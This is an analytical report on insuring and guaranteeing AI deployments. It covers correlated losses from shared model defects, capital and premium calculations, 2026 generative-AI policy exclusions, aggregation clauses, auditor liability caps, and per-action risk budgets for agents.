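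Flo and Rudolf planned to price their AI policies with claims data from human professionals. They would have paid legal experts to count the serious mistakes in documents written by an AI system and by lawyers, then multiplied the AI's count by a safety factor because people are better at spotting human mistakes. If the result was below the lawyers' rate, the AI would get the same premium as the lawyers. This is a sensible way to estimate expected loss, but not the cost of capital, because lawyers at different firms mostly make unrelated mistakes, while an AI system can make the same mistake at many firms.

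Zhu would make an agent's permissions a main pricing factor, ahead of the client's revenue. These include permission to move money, contact outsiders, change live software, approve loans or control machinery. Zhu also warns that clients may supervise their agents less once they have cover. The client's sector also affects the premium, because the same error costs more in some businesses than in others. When Xu and colleagues simulated charging every customer of an AI product the same price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Some proposals, such as *Insuring Every Action* (2026), would price each action before the agent takes it.

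Some insurers already do this in part. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests models before offering cover and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company told Fortune (2025) that its prices reflect how safe a system is. But Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that much more of the market still prices AI companies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. Proeve has seen no public demonstration that evaluation scores predict losses, and points out that a score isn't independent when the insurer is also the evaluator.

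Discounts for good safety can be substantial. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. For AI, the right discount depends on whether a precaution still works during a shared failure. Take a client who would pay $58,400 in the portfolio where everyone uses one model:

- If it halves its own risk of unrelated failures, its expected loss falls to $12,500, but it is as exposed to the shared defect as before. Its premium falls by only 12%, to $51,500.
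- If it instead requires human approval for large payments, and this halves its chance of a loss when the shared defect strikes, its premium falls by 38%, to $36,100.

A guarantor that treats accumulation as a multiplier, as in the formula from Trout and colleagues, would underprice the first case by $15,000. The multiplier for this portfolio is 2.92 ($58,400 divided by $20,000), which gives a premium of $36,500 on an expected loss of $12,500.

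### Charging for uncertain estimates

The guarantor doesn't know that the yearly chance of the shared failure is 1%. Gomes notes that insurers can only extrapolate from events such as cloud outages and faulty model releases. Suppose the evidence fits yearly chances of 0.2%, 1% and 5% equally well. The middle value is 1%, but the average is about 2.1%, which raises the premium from $58,400 to about $63,300. A guarantor that wanted its premium to be high enough even if the chance was 5% would charge $76,800.

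Charging for the average is enough if the guarantor makes many unrelated guesses, because those that are too high offset those that are too low. Here it applies one guess to all 200 clients, so if the true chance is 5%, a premium of $63,300 is $13,500 too low on every contract. This is a good reason to charge more than the average, though there is no formula for how much more.

Weil sees this surcharge as a useful tax on opacity, because a developer can lower it by making its systems easier to evaluate. But a hospital that builds on another company's model can't open that model to inspection, so it would pay for the developer's secrecy until it switched to another model. Rosanes reports that Pocock of Gallagher Re warns that insurers without independent access to models could end up charging for uncertainty rather than risk.

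### The winner's curse

Competition, however, pushes premiums down. When several insurers bid for a client, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to win, and that estimate is usually too low, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. An insurer whose estimates are right on average across all the clients it bids for can therefore still lose money on those it wins.

Suppose a client's true expected loss is $20,000, and insurers' independent estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of $5,000. If five insurers each bid their own estimate, the lowest bid will average about $14,200. With ten bidders, it will average about $12,300. To break even, each insurer has to add about $5,800 to its estimate when there are five bidders and $7,700 when there are ten, so an insurer should bid higher when it has more competitors.

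This correction assumes that insurers make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones because they use AI too. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an error in one foundation model can affect several insurers' calculations at once. Their bids would then be closer together, which weakens the winner's curse, but all of them could be too low, and a client or regulator would not discover this by comparing quotes.

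Insurers can also underprice deliberately. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects some insurers to charge too little for AI cover to win market share and collect data on losses before their rivals do.

A guarantor with too little capital can underprice without making a mistake. With $20 million of capital, the guarantor in the running example would pay out far less than it owes after a shared failure, so it could charge about $24,200 and still earn its investors 8% on average. A guarantor with enough capital would have to charge $58,400.

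### What insurers charge

Insurers publish few prices for AI cover. Trout gives typical premiums for two related kinds of insurance, and an estimate for catastrophic AI risk based on conversations with insurers. One of the two kinds, technology errors and omissions insurance, covers claims that a company's technology or services failed a customer.

| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium per $1 million |
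|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $500 to $5,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $3,000 to $30,000 |
| Catastrophic AI risk, with a limit of a few hundred million dollars | about 6% to 10% | $60,000 to $100,000 |

These rates limit how much capital can stand behind each policy. If investors want an 8% return, a premium of $5,000 per $1 million of cover could pay for at most $62,500 of capital, even with no claims. An insurer charging typical cyber rates therefore can't hold enough capital for a failure that leads half its clients to claim their full limit, unless other business pays for that capital. It has to exclude such failures, pass the risk on, or accept that it may be unable to pay. The estimated premium for catastrophic AI risk would pay for capital equal to most or all of the limit.

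### Whether buyers will pay

Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest correlated loss from a shared model failure "would exceed any plausible cedent willingness-to-pay", where a cedent is an insurer that passes risk on to another. They give no calculation, but we can use the running example to roughly test this claim for the businesses that would ultimately pay.

Xu and colleagues propose that a deployment is viable if its value to the buyer is at least the sum of the expected claims, the charge for extreme losses, safety controls and administration. An agent that saves a company $200,000 a year and needs $20,000 of controls would easily meet this condition with a premium of $58,400 for the full policy. The buyer might still prefer a policy that excludes shared failures. It would cost about $17,000, because the guarantor would need little capital for the unrelated failures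 that remain.

The other $41,400 buys protection against a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $1 million. That is more than eight times the client's expected loss of $5,000 a year. Economists often assume that losing a given share of wealth is equally painful at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a company with $2 million of assets would pay at most about $7,000 for this protection, and one with $1.1 million, which the loss would nearly wipe out, would pay at most about $13,000.

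A company with less than $1 million has even less reason to pay if the loss is a legal liability, because it would be judgment-proof.

So the claim by Leung and colleagues holds for these buyers, but not for every shared failure. If the failure hit only 20 of the 200 clients, the full policy would cost $26,400. Cheaper capital would also lower the price, since nearly all of the extra price is the return to investors. Making the shared failure less likely would lower it only slightly. If a guarantor holds enough capital to pay such a claim in full, a 1% chance of paying $1 costs buyers about nine times the expected claim, and a 0.15% chance costs them about 54 times.

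There is less evidence about real buyers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI, but this doesn't show how much they would pay. Flo and Rudolf interviewed 20 potential customers. Several companies selling AI to lawyers wanted a policy and would have paid immediately, although at least one needed it mainly to satisfy a contract. Many others said that money wouldn't make up for the damage to their reputation, or hadn't thought much about AI risks.

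The largest developers may be different. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that they are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. As an insurer, he has an interest in describing demand as strong. Weil thinks these developers have little reason to insure against damages too large for them to pay anyway. Both could be right, because a developer with $50 billion of assets has a reason to protect those assets, but not to buy cover for damages above that amount.

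### Making cover compulsory

If buyers won't pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, a government can require them to. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, and Weil wants it for frontier developers. Weil accepts that high premiums might force some companies to slow down or change direction, and thinks the system would then be working as intended.

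A mandate forces companies to buy cover, but the capital still costs $7.68 million a year in the running example. A mandate can also make underpricing worse, because a company that buys insurance only to comply with the law has little reason to care whether the insurer could pay after a shared failure, and will prefer a guarantor charging $24,200 to one charging $58,400. Any mandate therefore needs rules for the guarantor's capital as well as the client's cover.

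Trout compares two designs. The worse one makes many developers and users of AI buy policies with limits of about $100 million, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to compete on price without studying the risk closely, while the largest AI companies insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The better design applies only to a few frontier developers and named catastrophic risks. It requires limits of $2 billion or more, bars companies from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, and accepts only insurers with a high financial-strength rating.

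Trout estimates that annual premiums for smaller limits would be 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, which Trout thinks the major developers could afford. Supply is the harder problem, because Trout expects private insurers to stop offering cover well below $2 billion, probably not far above $500 million. The government would then have to push AI developers or insurers into forming a joint insurer.

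Putting the duty on developers would also give them a financial reason to prevent defects. If 200 businesses each insure against the same defect, together they pay for about as much capital as the developer would if it bought a single policy covering all of them. But only the developer can make the defect less likely, and it would pay a lower premium if it convinced the insurer that it had.

### Why a higher price can't replace capital in the first year

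A guarantor with $20 million cannot make up for its missing capital by charging the full $58,400. It would collect $11.7 million from its 200 clients and have $31.7 million to pay claims. If the shared failure happened that year, clients would recover 32 cents on the dollar. The extra $38,400 in each premium is enough to pay investors for the use of $96 million, but the guarantor still has to raise that capital.

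The guarantor would have to charge each client $400,000 for $1 million of cover to pay the $100 million loss from its existing capital and one year's premiums. A client would probably accept that price only if it expected to fail.

High premiums can build up capital over time. In a year without a shared failure, claims average about $3 million, so a guarantor charging $58,400 would keep about $8.7 million if it paid its investors nothing. It could first cover a shared failure in its ninth year. The chance of one happening before then is 7.7%, and the guarantor would have charged clients in the first eight years full price for a guarantee it couldn't yet honour.

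## Writing limits into the contract

A guarantor that cannot raise $96 million of capital can promise less. Insurance contracts contain several clauses that do this, but most limit what one client can claim, while the guarantor's main risk is that many clients claim at once. To limit its total loss from a single defect, it needs a cap on all its clients' combined claims.

### What each clause bounds

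A *limit per claim* is the most the guarantor pays for one claim. A client that fails five times in a year could collect it five times, so insurers usually add a *yearly total limit* (an "aggregate limit") on what one client can claim. With a yearly total of $1 million, no client can cost the guarantor in the running example more than that in damages. The guarantor still owes $200 million if all 200 clients fail, and every new contract adds another $1 million.

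These limits may not cap legal costs. Under a standard American general liability policy, the insurer also pays for the client's legal defence, and these costs do not count towards the limit. If 100 clients each needed $250,000 of legal defence after a shared failure, the guarantor would owe $25 million, more than it has, before paying any damages.

A *deductible* is the first part of a loss, which the client pays. It protects the guarantor well against defects that do a little damage to each of many clients. A defect that cost 150 clients $40,000 each would cost the guarantor $6 million without a deductible, and nothing with a deductible of $100,000. A deductible helps much less when each loss is large.

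A *sublimit* is a lower limit for one kind of loss, and an *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from the contract. Some insurers already apply sublimits to AI risks, according to an article in National Law Review.

The table shows how much the guarantor would pay under each clause if a model defect cost every affected client $1 million. Each contract also has a $1 million limit, and the table excludes legal costs.

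| Clause | Defect hits 100 clients | Defect hits all 200 | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1m per claim | $100m | $200m | Repeated claims by one client |
| Yearly total of $1m per client | $100m | $200m | The number of clients |
| Deductible of $100,000 | $90m | $180m | Large losses |
| Sublimit of $100,000 for model defects | $10m | $20m | The number of clients |
| Cap of $10m on all claims from one cause | $10m | $10m | Several causes in one year; what counts as one cause |
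| Exclusion of model defects | $0 | $0 | Disputes over what caused a loss |

A sublimit and a cap on one cause can cost the guarantor the same amount, but they differ in who bears the uncertainty. With a $100,000 sublimit, each client knows what it will receive, while the guarantor's total payout grows with the number of clients affected. A $10 million cap fixes the guarantor's total, so each client's payment depends on how many others the defect affects.

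### A cap on all claims from one cause

Suppose the guarantor adds a clause to all 200 contracts capping its total payout at $10 million, and the shared failure then hits 100 clients. Each of them loses $1 million and has a guarantee with a $1 million limit, but receives only $100,000. Together, the clients bear the other $90 million.

The cap cuts the guarantor's 99.5% VaR from $100 million to $10 million and its expected loss from $4 million to $3.1 million, so the guarantor needs about $7 million of capital instead of $96 million. With an 8% return to investors, the price falls from $58,400 to about $18,300, only about $1,300 more than a policy that excludes shared failures entirely.

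The affected clients may do worse than they would without a cap. An uncapped guarantor with $24 million would have gone bankrupt and paid them $240,000 each. The capped guarantor pays them less but survives with about $13 million to back its promises to the other 100 clients. This is defensible if clients know about the cap when they sign. A vendor that advertises a "$1 million guarantee" without mentioning the cap is misleading its customers about the kind of failure they are least able to assess.

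Every contract the guarantor signs with another user of the same model also reduces what existing clients can expect to receive, because they all share one cap. If a defect hits ten clients, each receives the full $1 million, but if it hits 200, each receives $50,000. Existing clients can't see this happening unless the guarantor tells them how many clients share the cap.

The guarantor could limit its sales instead. If it covered no more than ten users of any one model, it could pay all of them in full for $10 million. With three dominant providers and one main model from each, it would have about 30 clients, plus a few that use other models. Its business would be much smaller, but each client would have the full coverage its contract appears to promise.

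Clients also need to know how they would divide the $10 million. If the guarantor pays claims in the order they arrive, the first ten clients receive $1 million each and the other 90 receive nothing. If they share equally, the guarantor cannot calculate the final payments until the claims deadline passes. Since at most 200 clients can share the money, it can safely pay each client $50,000 straight away and the rest later.

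A cap per cause still allows several payments in a year. Three unrelated defects could cost $30 million, which is more than the guarantor has. The guarantor could add a yearly cap of $20 million on all claims from all clients, which would make it almost impossible for damages to bankrupt it. But then a client might go unpaid because other claims had already used up the cap, even if its failure had nothing to do with theirs.

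### What counts as one cause

The cap's reliability depends on how the contract defines a cause. Insurers use *aggregation clauses* to combine related claims into one. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords distinguished an event, which happens at a particular time and place, from a cause, which can be a continuing state of affairs. A clause about claims from "one originating cause" therefore combines more claims than a clause about "one event".

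A model defect fits the wider wording better. It may go unnoticed for months, then lead to a wrong dose at a hospital in March and a mistaken payment at a bank in June. The two losses plausibly have one originating cause but would be hard to describe as one event. Trout and colleagues note that the traditional tests, which are based on how close losses were in time and place, work poorly for digital failures.

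Suppose the defect appears in four products built on the same model, and 25 clients using each product lose $1 million each. If a court finds one cause, the guarantor owes $10 million. If it treats each product as a separate cause, the guarantor owes $40 million and is bankrupt. If it treats each client's failure as separate, the cap has no effect and the guarantor owes $100 million.

Trout and colleagues recall one such dispute, in which billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Juries found one event for insurers whose wording combined losses from a series of similar causes, and two for insurers whose wording did not define the term.

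Whether a client wants its losses counted as one event or several depends on the contract's terms and the size of the losses. If a contract has a $1 million limit per event and no yearly limit, a client facing ten claims of $1 million will argue that there were ten events. If the contract also has a $100,000 deductible per event and 300 customers each lose $10,000, the client will argue that there was only one event. The guarantor would then pay its full $1 million limit on a combined loss of $3 million, instead of paying nothing because each loss is below the deductible.

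Lloyds TSB, a British bank, lost an argument like this in 2003. About 22,000 customers had claimed compensation for bad pension advice, none for more than about £35,000, and the bank's insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim. The bank argued that the claims should count as one because they all resulted from its failure to train its sales staff properly. The House of Lords held that the policy's wording did not allow this, which left every claim below the deductible.

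Wide wording such as "originating cause" can combine failures that clients would reasonably consider separate. If a provider released two unrelated defects six months apart, the guarantor could blame both on poor testing and pay $10 million instead of $20 million. Vague wording is also risky for the guarantor, since American courts usually resolve ambiguities against the insurer that wrote the policy.

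Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) count as one loss if they come from one bad dataset. A guarantor might define a single cause as the same fault in the same version of a model. It would still have to decide what happens when the fault survives into the next version, and who determines whether two faults are the same. An independent engineer named in the contract would probably settle that last question faster than a court.

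### The 2026 exclusions for generative AI

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI instead of capping what they pay for it. Most older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call *silent* cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk and writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims by customers and the public. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes three forms:

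- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for a company's products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it groups a chatbot that answers one question at a time with an agent that acts over long periods.

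Some insurers have gone further, including W. R. Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Berkley introduced it for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance.

Filings with state regulators give the best evidence of how quickly the exclusions are spreading. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. The title of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), overstates the evidence, because the records are state filings,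 and one filing may apply to thousands of policies or to none. That article lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W. R. Berkley among the companies that had filed by April.

An insurer can get permission to use a form and then not use it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

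Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a client's main policy reaches its limit. Insurers are thus protecting their largest potential payments first. Seven companies made more than 60% of the filings.

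Regulators have rarely objected. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41% of filings and refused less than 1%, while Trout and colleagues report an approval rate above 80%. The approval rates may differ because Insuraviews counted filings still waiting for a decision. When regulators did refuse, they cited overly broad wording, missing definitions, the removal of the insurer's duty to defend its client, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

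### Insurers' reasons and clients' objections

Insurers say they cannot see inside AI systems, model the losses or rule out very large-scale harm, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'*. Correlation is central to the last concern. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who warned of thousands of simultaneous claims, thinks the industry could handle a single $400 million loss. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse the client.

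There is also a good case for ending silent cover, because an insurer that doesn't know which policies cover AI cannot charge for the risk or add up its exposure. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, Lloyd's required insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber attacks. But Leung and colleagues observe that the AI exclusions reduce ambiguity by removing cover, when insurers could have clarified what they cover instead.

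Clients object most strongly to the words "arising out of". An insurer may be able to use them to refuse a claim even if AI was only one of several causes. Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could rely on CG 40 47 to refuse it.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argues that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Saini (2026) quotes both in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle also says there have been very few claims so far, but that is weak evidence about correlated failures. Brokers earn money by arranging cover,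 so they have an interest in keeping it available.

Fenwick warns that gaps in cover can also appear when insurers change different policies independently. One AI failure might involve a data breach, a faulty service and a discrimination claim, and each of the client's insurers could have excluded the part that another was expected to pay. The law firm Jones Day, however, argues in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that existing product liability, employment, cyber and other policies often cover AI losses, though it expects insurers to remove some of this cover at renewal.

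Buying back the cover that AI exclusions remove may not be easy. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance, but Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) yet replaces the cover lost to AI exclusions. Specialists sell some cover outside that system. One of them, Testudo, planned at its launch to insure companies that use other firms' AI, but not those that sell AI products or customise foundation models. Many of a certifier's clients would be in the excluded group.

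A general AI exclusion removes far more cover than a guarantor worried about correlation needs to. The guarantor in the running example could instead exclude only shared failures and sell the remaining cover for about $17,000.

### Excluding failures of the model provider

Trout and colleagues recommend a narrower exclusion for failures of the model provider, which applies to hallucinations, outages and defects throughout a model. It would remove most of the accumulation, but it could also remove cover for many ordinary failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy for one customer, which may affect nobody else. An exclusion that applied only if the same fault caused losses at, say, more than 20 companies would keep cover for such mistakes, but the guarantor would have to find out what had happened at other companies before it could refuse a claim.

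The guarantor may find it difficult to prove what caused a loss. Trout and colleagues say that without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a client configured it. Suppose the guarantor excludes model defects, and the shared failure hits 100 clients. With break-even premiums, the guarantor has about $23 million, so to stay solvent it must show that the exclusion applies to at least 77 of those clients. The contract should therefore require clients to keep suitable logs and state who bears the loss if the logs are missing.

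The legal disputes would be correlated too. If 100 contracts contain the same exclusion, one court decision about its meaning could settle the disputes over all of them. Courts have yet to test the new AI exclusions, according to another article in National Law Review. If the guarantor thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would reject its exclusion, the yearly chance of owing $100 million falls from 1% to 0.3%. That is below the 0.5% threshold of the European standard, so under VaR the guarantor would appear to need only about $6 million of capital, even though a shared failure could still leave it owing $100 million.

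### How much an insurer may stake on one risk

Guarantors that are licensed insurers may also face legal limits on a single risk. Washington State's insurance code bars a general insurer from risking more than 10% of its surplus (roughly its capital) on any one "subject of insurance", after deducting eligible reinsurance. New York also has a 10% rule, and bond and mortgage insurers have special rules.

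With $20 million of capital, the guarantor could risk at most $2 million on one subject. If each client counts as a separate subject, its $1 million contracts comply, and the rule doesn't stop it from signing 200 clients that use the same model.

For fire insurance, Washington instead counts all the properties that one fire could reasonably damage as a single subject, so an insurer cannot evade the limit by writing a separate policy for each house on a street. If the same rule applied to AI, all the users of one foundation model would be a single subject. The guarantor could then keep only two $1 million contracts per model, so the $10 million cap described above would be five times too high.

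The EU's standard formula for insurers' capital also deals with concentrations of fire risk, but without setting a maximum. The insurer finds the circle with a 200-metre radius in which it has insured the most property, then calculates the capital it would need if everything inside burned down. An AI regulator could similarly ask a guarantor to calculate the capital it would need if the most widely used model failed for every client using it. This would be more flexible than a 10% rule. It would also be harder to manipulate than a probability estimate, because the guarantor would only have to add up those clients' limits.

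### Liability caps for auditors

Auditors that give only an opinion can limit their liability too. The client can agree to a contractual cap, which limits what the auditor pays to a fixed sum or a multiple of its fee, or the law can set a maximum, called a statutory cap. The most detailed evidence comes from financial auditing, where a few firms check the accounts of most large companies.

*Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes* (Ewert, 2006), which London Economics produced for the European Commission, found that commercial insurance would cover less than 5% of the larger claims some firms faced. At the time, audit firms in the EU faced 16 claims of more than €160 million, five of them above €785 million. Once its network's own insurance had run out, the largest firm in Europe could survive a claim of about €540 million, spread over four or five years. A larger claim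 would cut the partners' income so much that many would leave.

The four largest accounting networks relied mainly on *captives*, insurance companies owned by their member firms. A captive can spread the cost of a moderate claim, but its capital consists of premiums from the firms it insures. When Arthur Andersen was collapsing after the Enron scandal, its captive could not pay earlier settlements because it faced new claims and expected no more premiums from the firm. An AI auditor that set up a captive would have the same problem if one flawed test led to claims from many clients.

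In 2006, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Greece and Slovenia had statutory caps on auditors' liability. The UK's Companies Act of the same year allowed auditors to agree a limit with their clients (law firm CMS, *In the event of a big 4 failure what are the opportunities*, 2006). Ewert concluded that caps would reduce the danger of a catastrophic claim but that no single level would suit every firm. A cap low enough to attract medium-sized firms to large audits might give the biggest firms too little reason to be careful.

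A cap doesn't ensure that insurers charge enough, either. In Germany, despite the statutory cap, auditors' insurers incurred claims equal to 189% of their premiums between 1997 and 2002. The European insurers' federation also disputed the need for caps. Its vice-president told The Accountant that he had seen no evidence of a shortage of cover, and that auditors simply did not like paying for it. The Ewert study partly supports this view, since it attributes the shortage to a lack of insurance at prices auditors could pass on to clients.

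A contractual cap generally binds only the client that agreed to it. In Ewert's data on claims against major European audit firms, companies brought 19% of the claims, and liquidators or administrators, who usually sue on a company's behalf, brought 38%. Shareholders, investors and directors brought 32%. A cap might therefore have applied to little more than half of the claims. Outsiders could bring a larger share of claims against AI auditors, because an AI system can injure people who have no connection to the company that uses it.

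Suppose an AI auditor has $20 million of capital and 200 clients, and caps its liability at $100,000 per audit. It could pay every client up to the cap even if it had negligently missed the same flaw in all 200 systems. But a client that lost $1 million would recover only $100,000, even if its failure had nothing to do with any other client's. In an average year, with four unrelated failures, the auditor would pay at most $400,000 and leave nearly all its capital unused. It could instead promise up to $1 million for each unrelated failure and cap its total liability for each shared cause at $10 million. Clients would be much better protected in ordinary years, but the auditor would have to track how many of them each cause could affect.

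## Controlling exposure while systems are running

A contract caps what a guarantor can owe each client, but the client's likelihood of failing and the number of others that would fail at the same time can both change within weeks of signing. A guarantor that never reassesses its clients' systems holds capital based on the ones it first assessed, which the clients may no longer be running.

### What changes after signing

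In the earlier model-update scenario, 60 of the guarantor's clients accepted updates automatically, and 45 of those let their agents move money or change records. If the other 15 grant the same permissions halfway through the year, the loss from a bad update rises from $27 million to $36 million, even though the guarantor has signed no new contracts and its limits still add up to $200 million.

Clients can also switch models. Suppose 100 clients use model A and 100 use model B, a defect in either model causes half its users to fail, and each failure costs $1 million. If 50 clients move from B to A because A's latest version is better, the cost of a defect in A rises from $50 million to $75 million.

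Heavier use causes more ordinary failures. If a client's risk grows in proportion to the work it gives its agents, doubling that work raises its yearly chance of failure from 2% to about 4%. If all 200 clients doubled their agents' work, the guarantor would expect nearly $8 million of claims against $4 million of premiums. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, task length would grow about eightfold during a one-year contract.

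Insurers may not notice these changes. In one survey that the group cites, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

### Reports, reassessment, suspension and notice

To keep its register of shared causes up to date, the guarantor can require regular *usage reports* that list each client's models and versions, the number of tasks, and what its agents may do. Clients may report late or inaccurately, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track usage and controls directly. A provider can count a client's calls to its model, but it may not know whether the client's agent can make bank transfers.

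*Reassessment* should follow any major change, and the contract should list which changes count, such as a new model version, a new permission or a 50% rise in use. Until the new tests finish, the guarantor is liable for a system it hasn't assessed. The guarantor could ask clients to adopt updates in stages. If ten clients take an update a week before the other 190, and a defect that hits half its users shows up within that week, about five clients fail instead of 100. Staging works only if the provider keeps the old version available, and an urgent security fix can't wait a week.

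Suspending a certificate warns outsiders to stop relying on it, but doesn't end the guarantor's promise to pay unless the contract says so. If the guarantor could end cover as soon as it found a defect, clients would lose the guarantee just when they needed it. A fairer clause would keep all clients covered for, say, three days, and after that only those that had switched off the affected function.

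*Notice* to all clients that share a defect can save the guarantor from bankruptcy if the failures are spread over time. Suppose a defect would make 100 clients fail, five a day. Without notice, the guarantor's $24 million runs out on the fifth day. If the guarantor recognises the common cause on the second day, and clients switch off the affected function by the end of the third, only 15 fail. Notice doesn't help if an update does all its damage within an hour.

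### When monitoring makes clients safer

Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance describes how insurers in other fields have used similar tools, with mixed results. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they then became 30% safer. Car insurers also developed crash tests long before the US road safety regulator did.

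But another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurers of company directors often do little to restrain misconduct, and employment insurers mostly coach employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on improving the workplace. And the 30% figure comes from volunteers, so it may not apply to clients who accept monitoring only because a contract or law requires it.

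Trout concludes that insurers try hardest to reduce harm with large commercial clients, because the cost of dealing with each one is small compared with the stakes. They also do more when limits are large and the risk is catastrophic, because waiting to learn from claims is too risky. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders), are best at limiting moral hazard. Clear and strict liability also helps, because it leaves less room for lawyers to reduce claims without reducing harm.

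The guarantor in the running example is a specialist, but its clients are small. Monitoring that costs $5,000 per client must cut each client's yearly risk from 2% to 1.5% to pay for itself. Testing the shared model once costs much less per client. Clients can also do less in response to monitoring than a monitored driver, who can brake earlier. A hospital can't repair a foundation model, so it can only restrict what its agents do with it.

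### A risk budget for each agent

One proposal would have software enforce such restrictions before every consequential action. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out the method, which works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action that would change something outside itself, such as a payment, an email or a database entry. Reasoning and drafting text don't count.
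2. The contract has already fixed a safe alternative. For "send email" it is "save draft", and for "pay invoice" it is "draft payment for approval". The client can't choose the alternative after seeing the charge.
3. The software estimates how much riskier the action is than the alternative, and errs on the high side.
4. If this charge fits within the agent's remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the software subtracts the charge. If it doesn't fit, the software blocks the action, substitutes the safe alternative or asks a person.

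The true charge, before the software errs on the high side, is

charge = *ρ*(loss if the agent acts) − *ρ*(loss under the safe alternative)

where *ρ* is a measure of risk that gives extra weight to large losses. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. Chen's standard choice is

*ρ*(*L*) = (1/*γ*) ln E[*e*^(*γL*)]

and a larger *γ* means more caution. For example, suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and its alternative carries no risk. The expected loss is $100, but with *γ* = 0.0002 per dollar the charge is about $310.

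An agent with a budget of $1,000 might have a morning like this (the charges are illustrative):

| Proposed action | Charge | Budget before | What happens | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | $350 | $1,000 | The refund goes out | $650 |
| Delete a database table | $900 | $650 | The software logs the proposal | $650 |
| Email a signed contract | $200 | $650 | The email goes out | $450 |
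| Pay a supplier | $500 | $450 | A person must approve the payment | $450 |

The charges for the two completed actions come to $550. The budget doesn't recover if they turn out to be harmless.

Chen proves that if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimates are high enough for every action the software checks, then with at least that probability the true charges for all the completed actions add up to no more than the starting budget. The software subtracts each estimate from the budget and never lets the balance fall below zero, so the estimates can't total more than the starting budget. If no estimate is too low, the true charges can't exceed it either. Chen states that most of the statistical difficulty lies in making the estimates high enough with the required probability.

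The guarantee also limits only risk charges, so an action with a charge of $310 can still lose $10,000. *Insuring Every Action*, Chen's companion study, gives a version that limits losses, but it requires much higher charges. Each charge must cover the extra loss from its action with high probability, and the permitted chances of individual charges falling short must add up to no more than the overall chance of failure. For 99% confidence over 1,000 actions, with the permitted error spread evenly, each charge must be sufficient with 99.999% probability. The action with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 would then need a charge of the full $10,000. Verifying that a type of charge met this standard could take about 300,000 trials in which no loss exceeded the charge.

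### How large the budgets need to be

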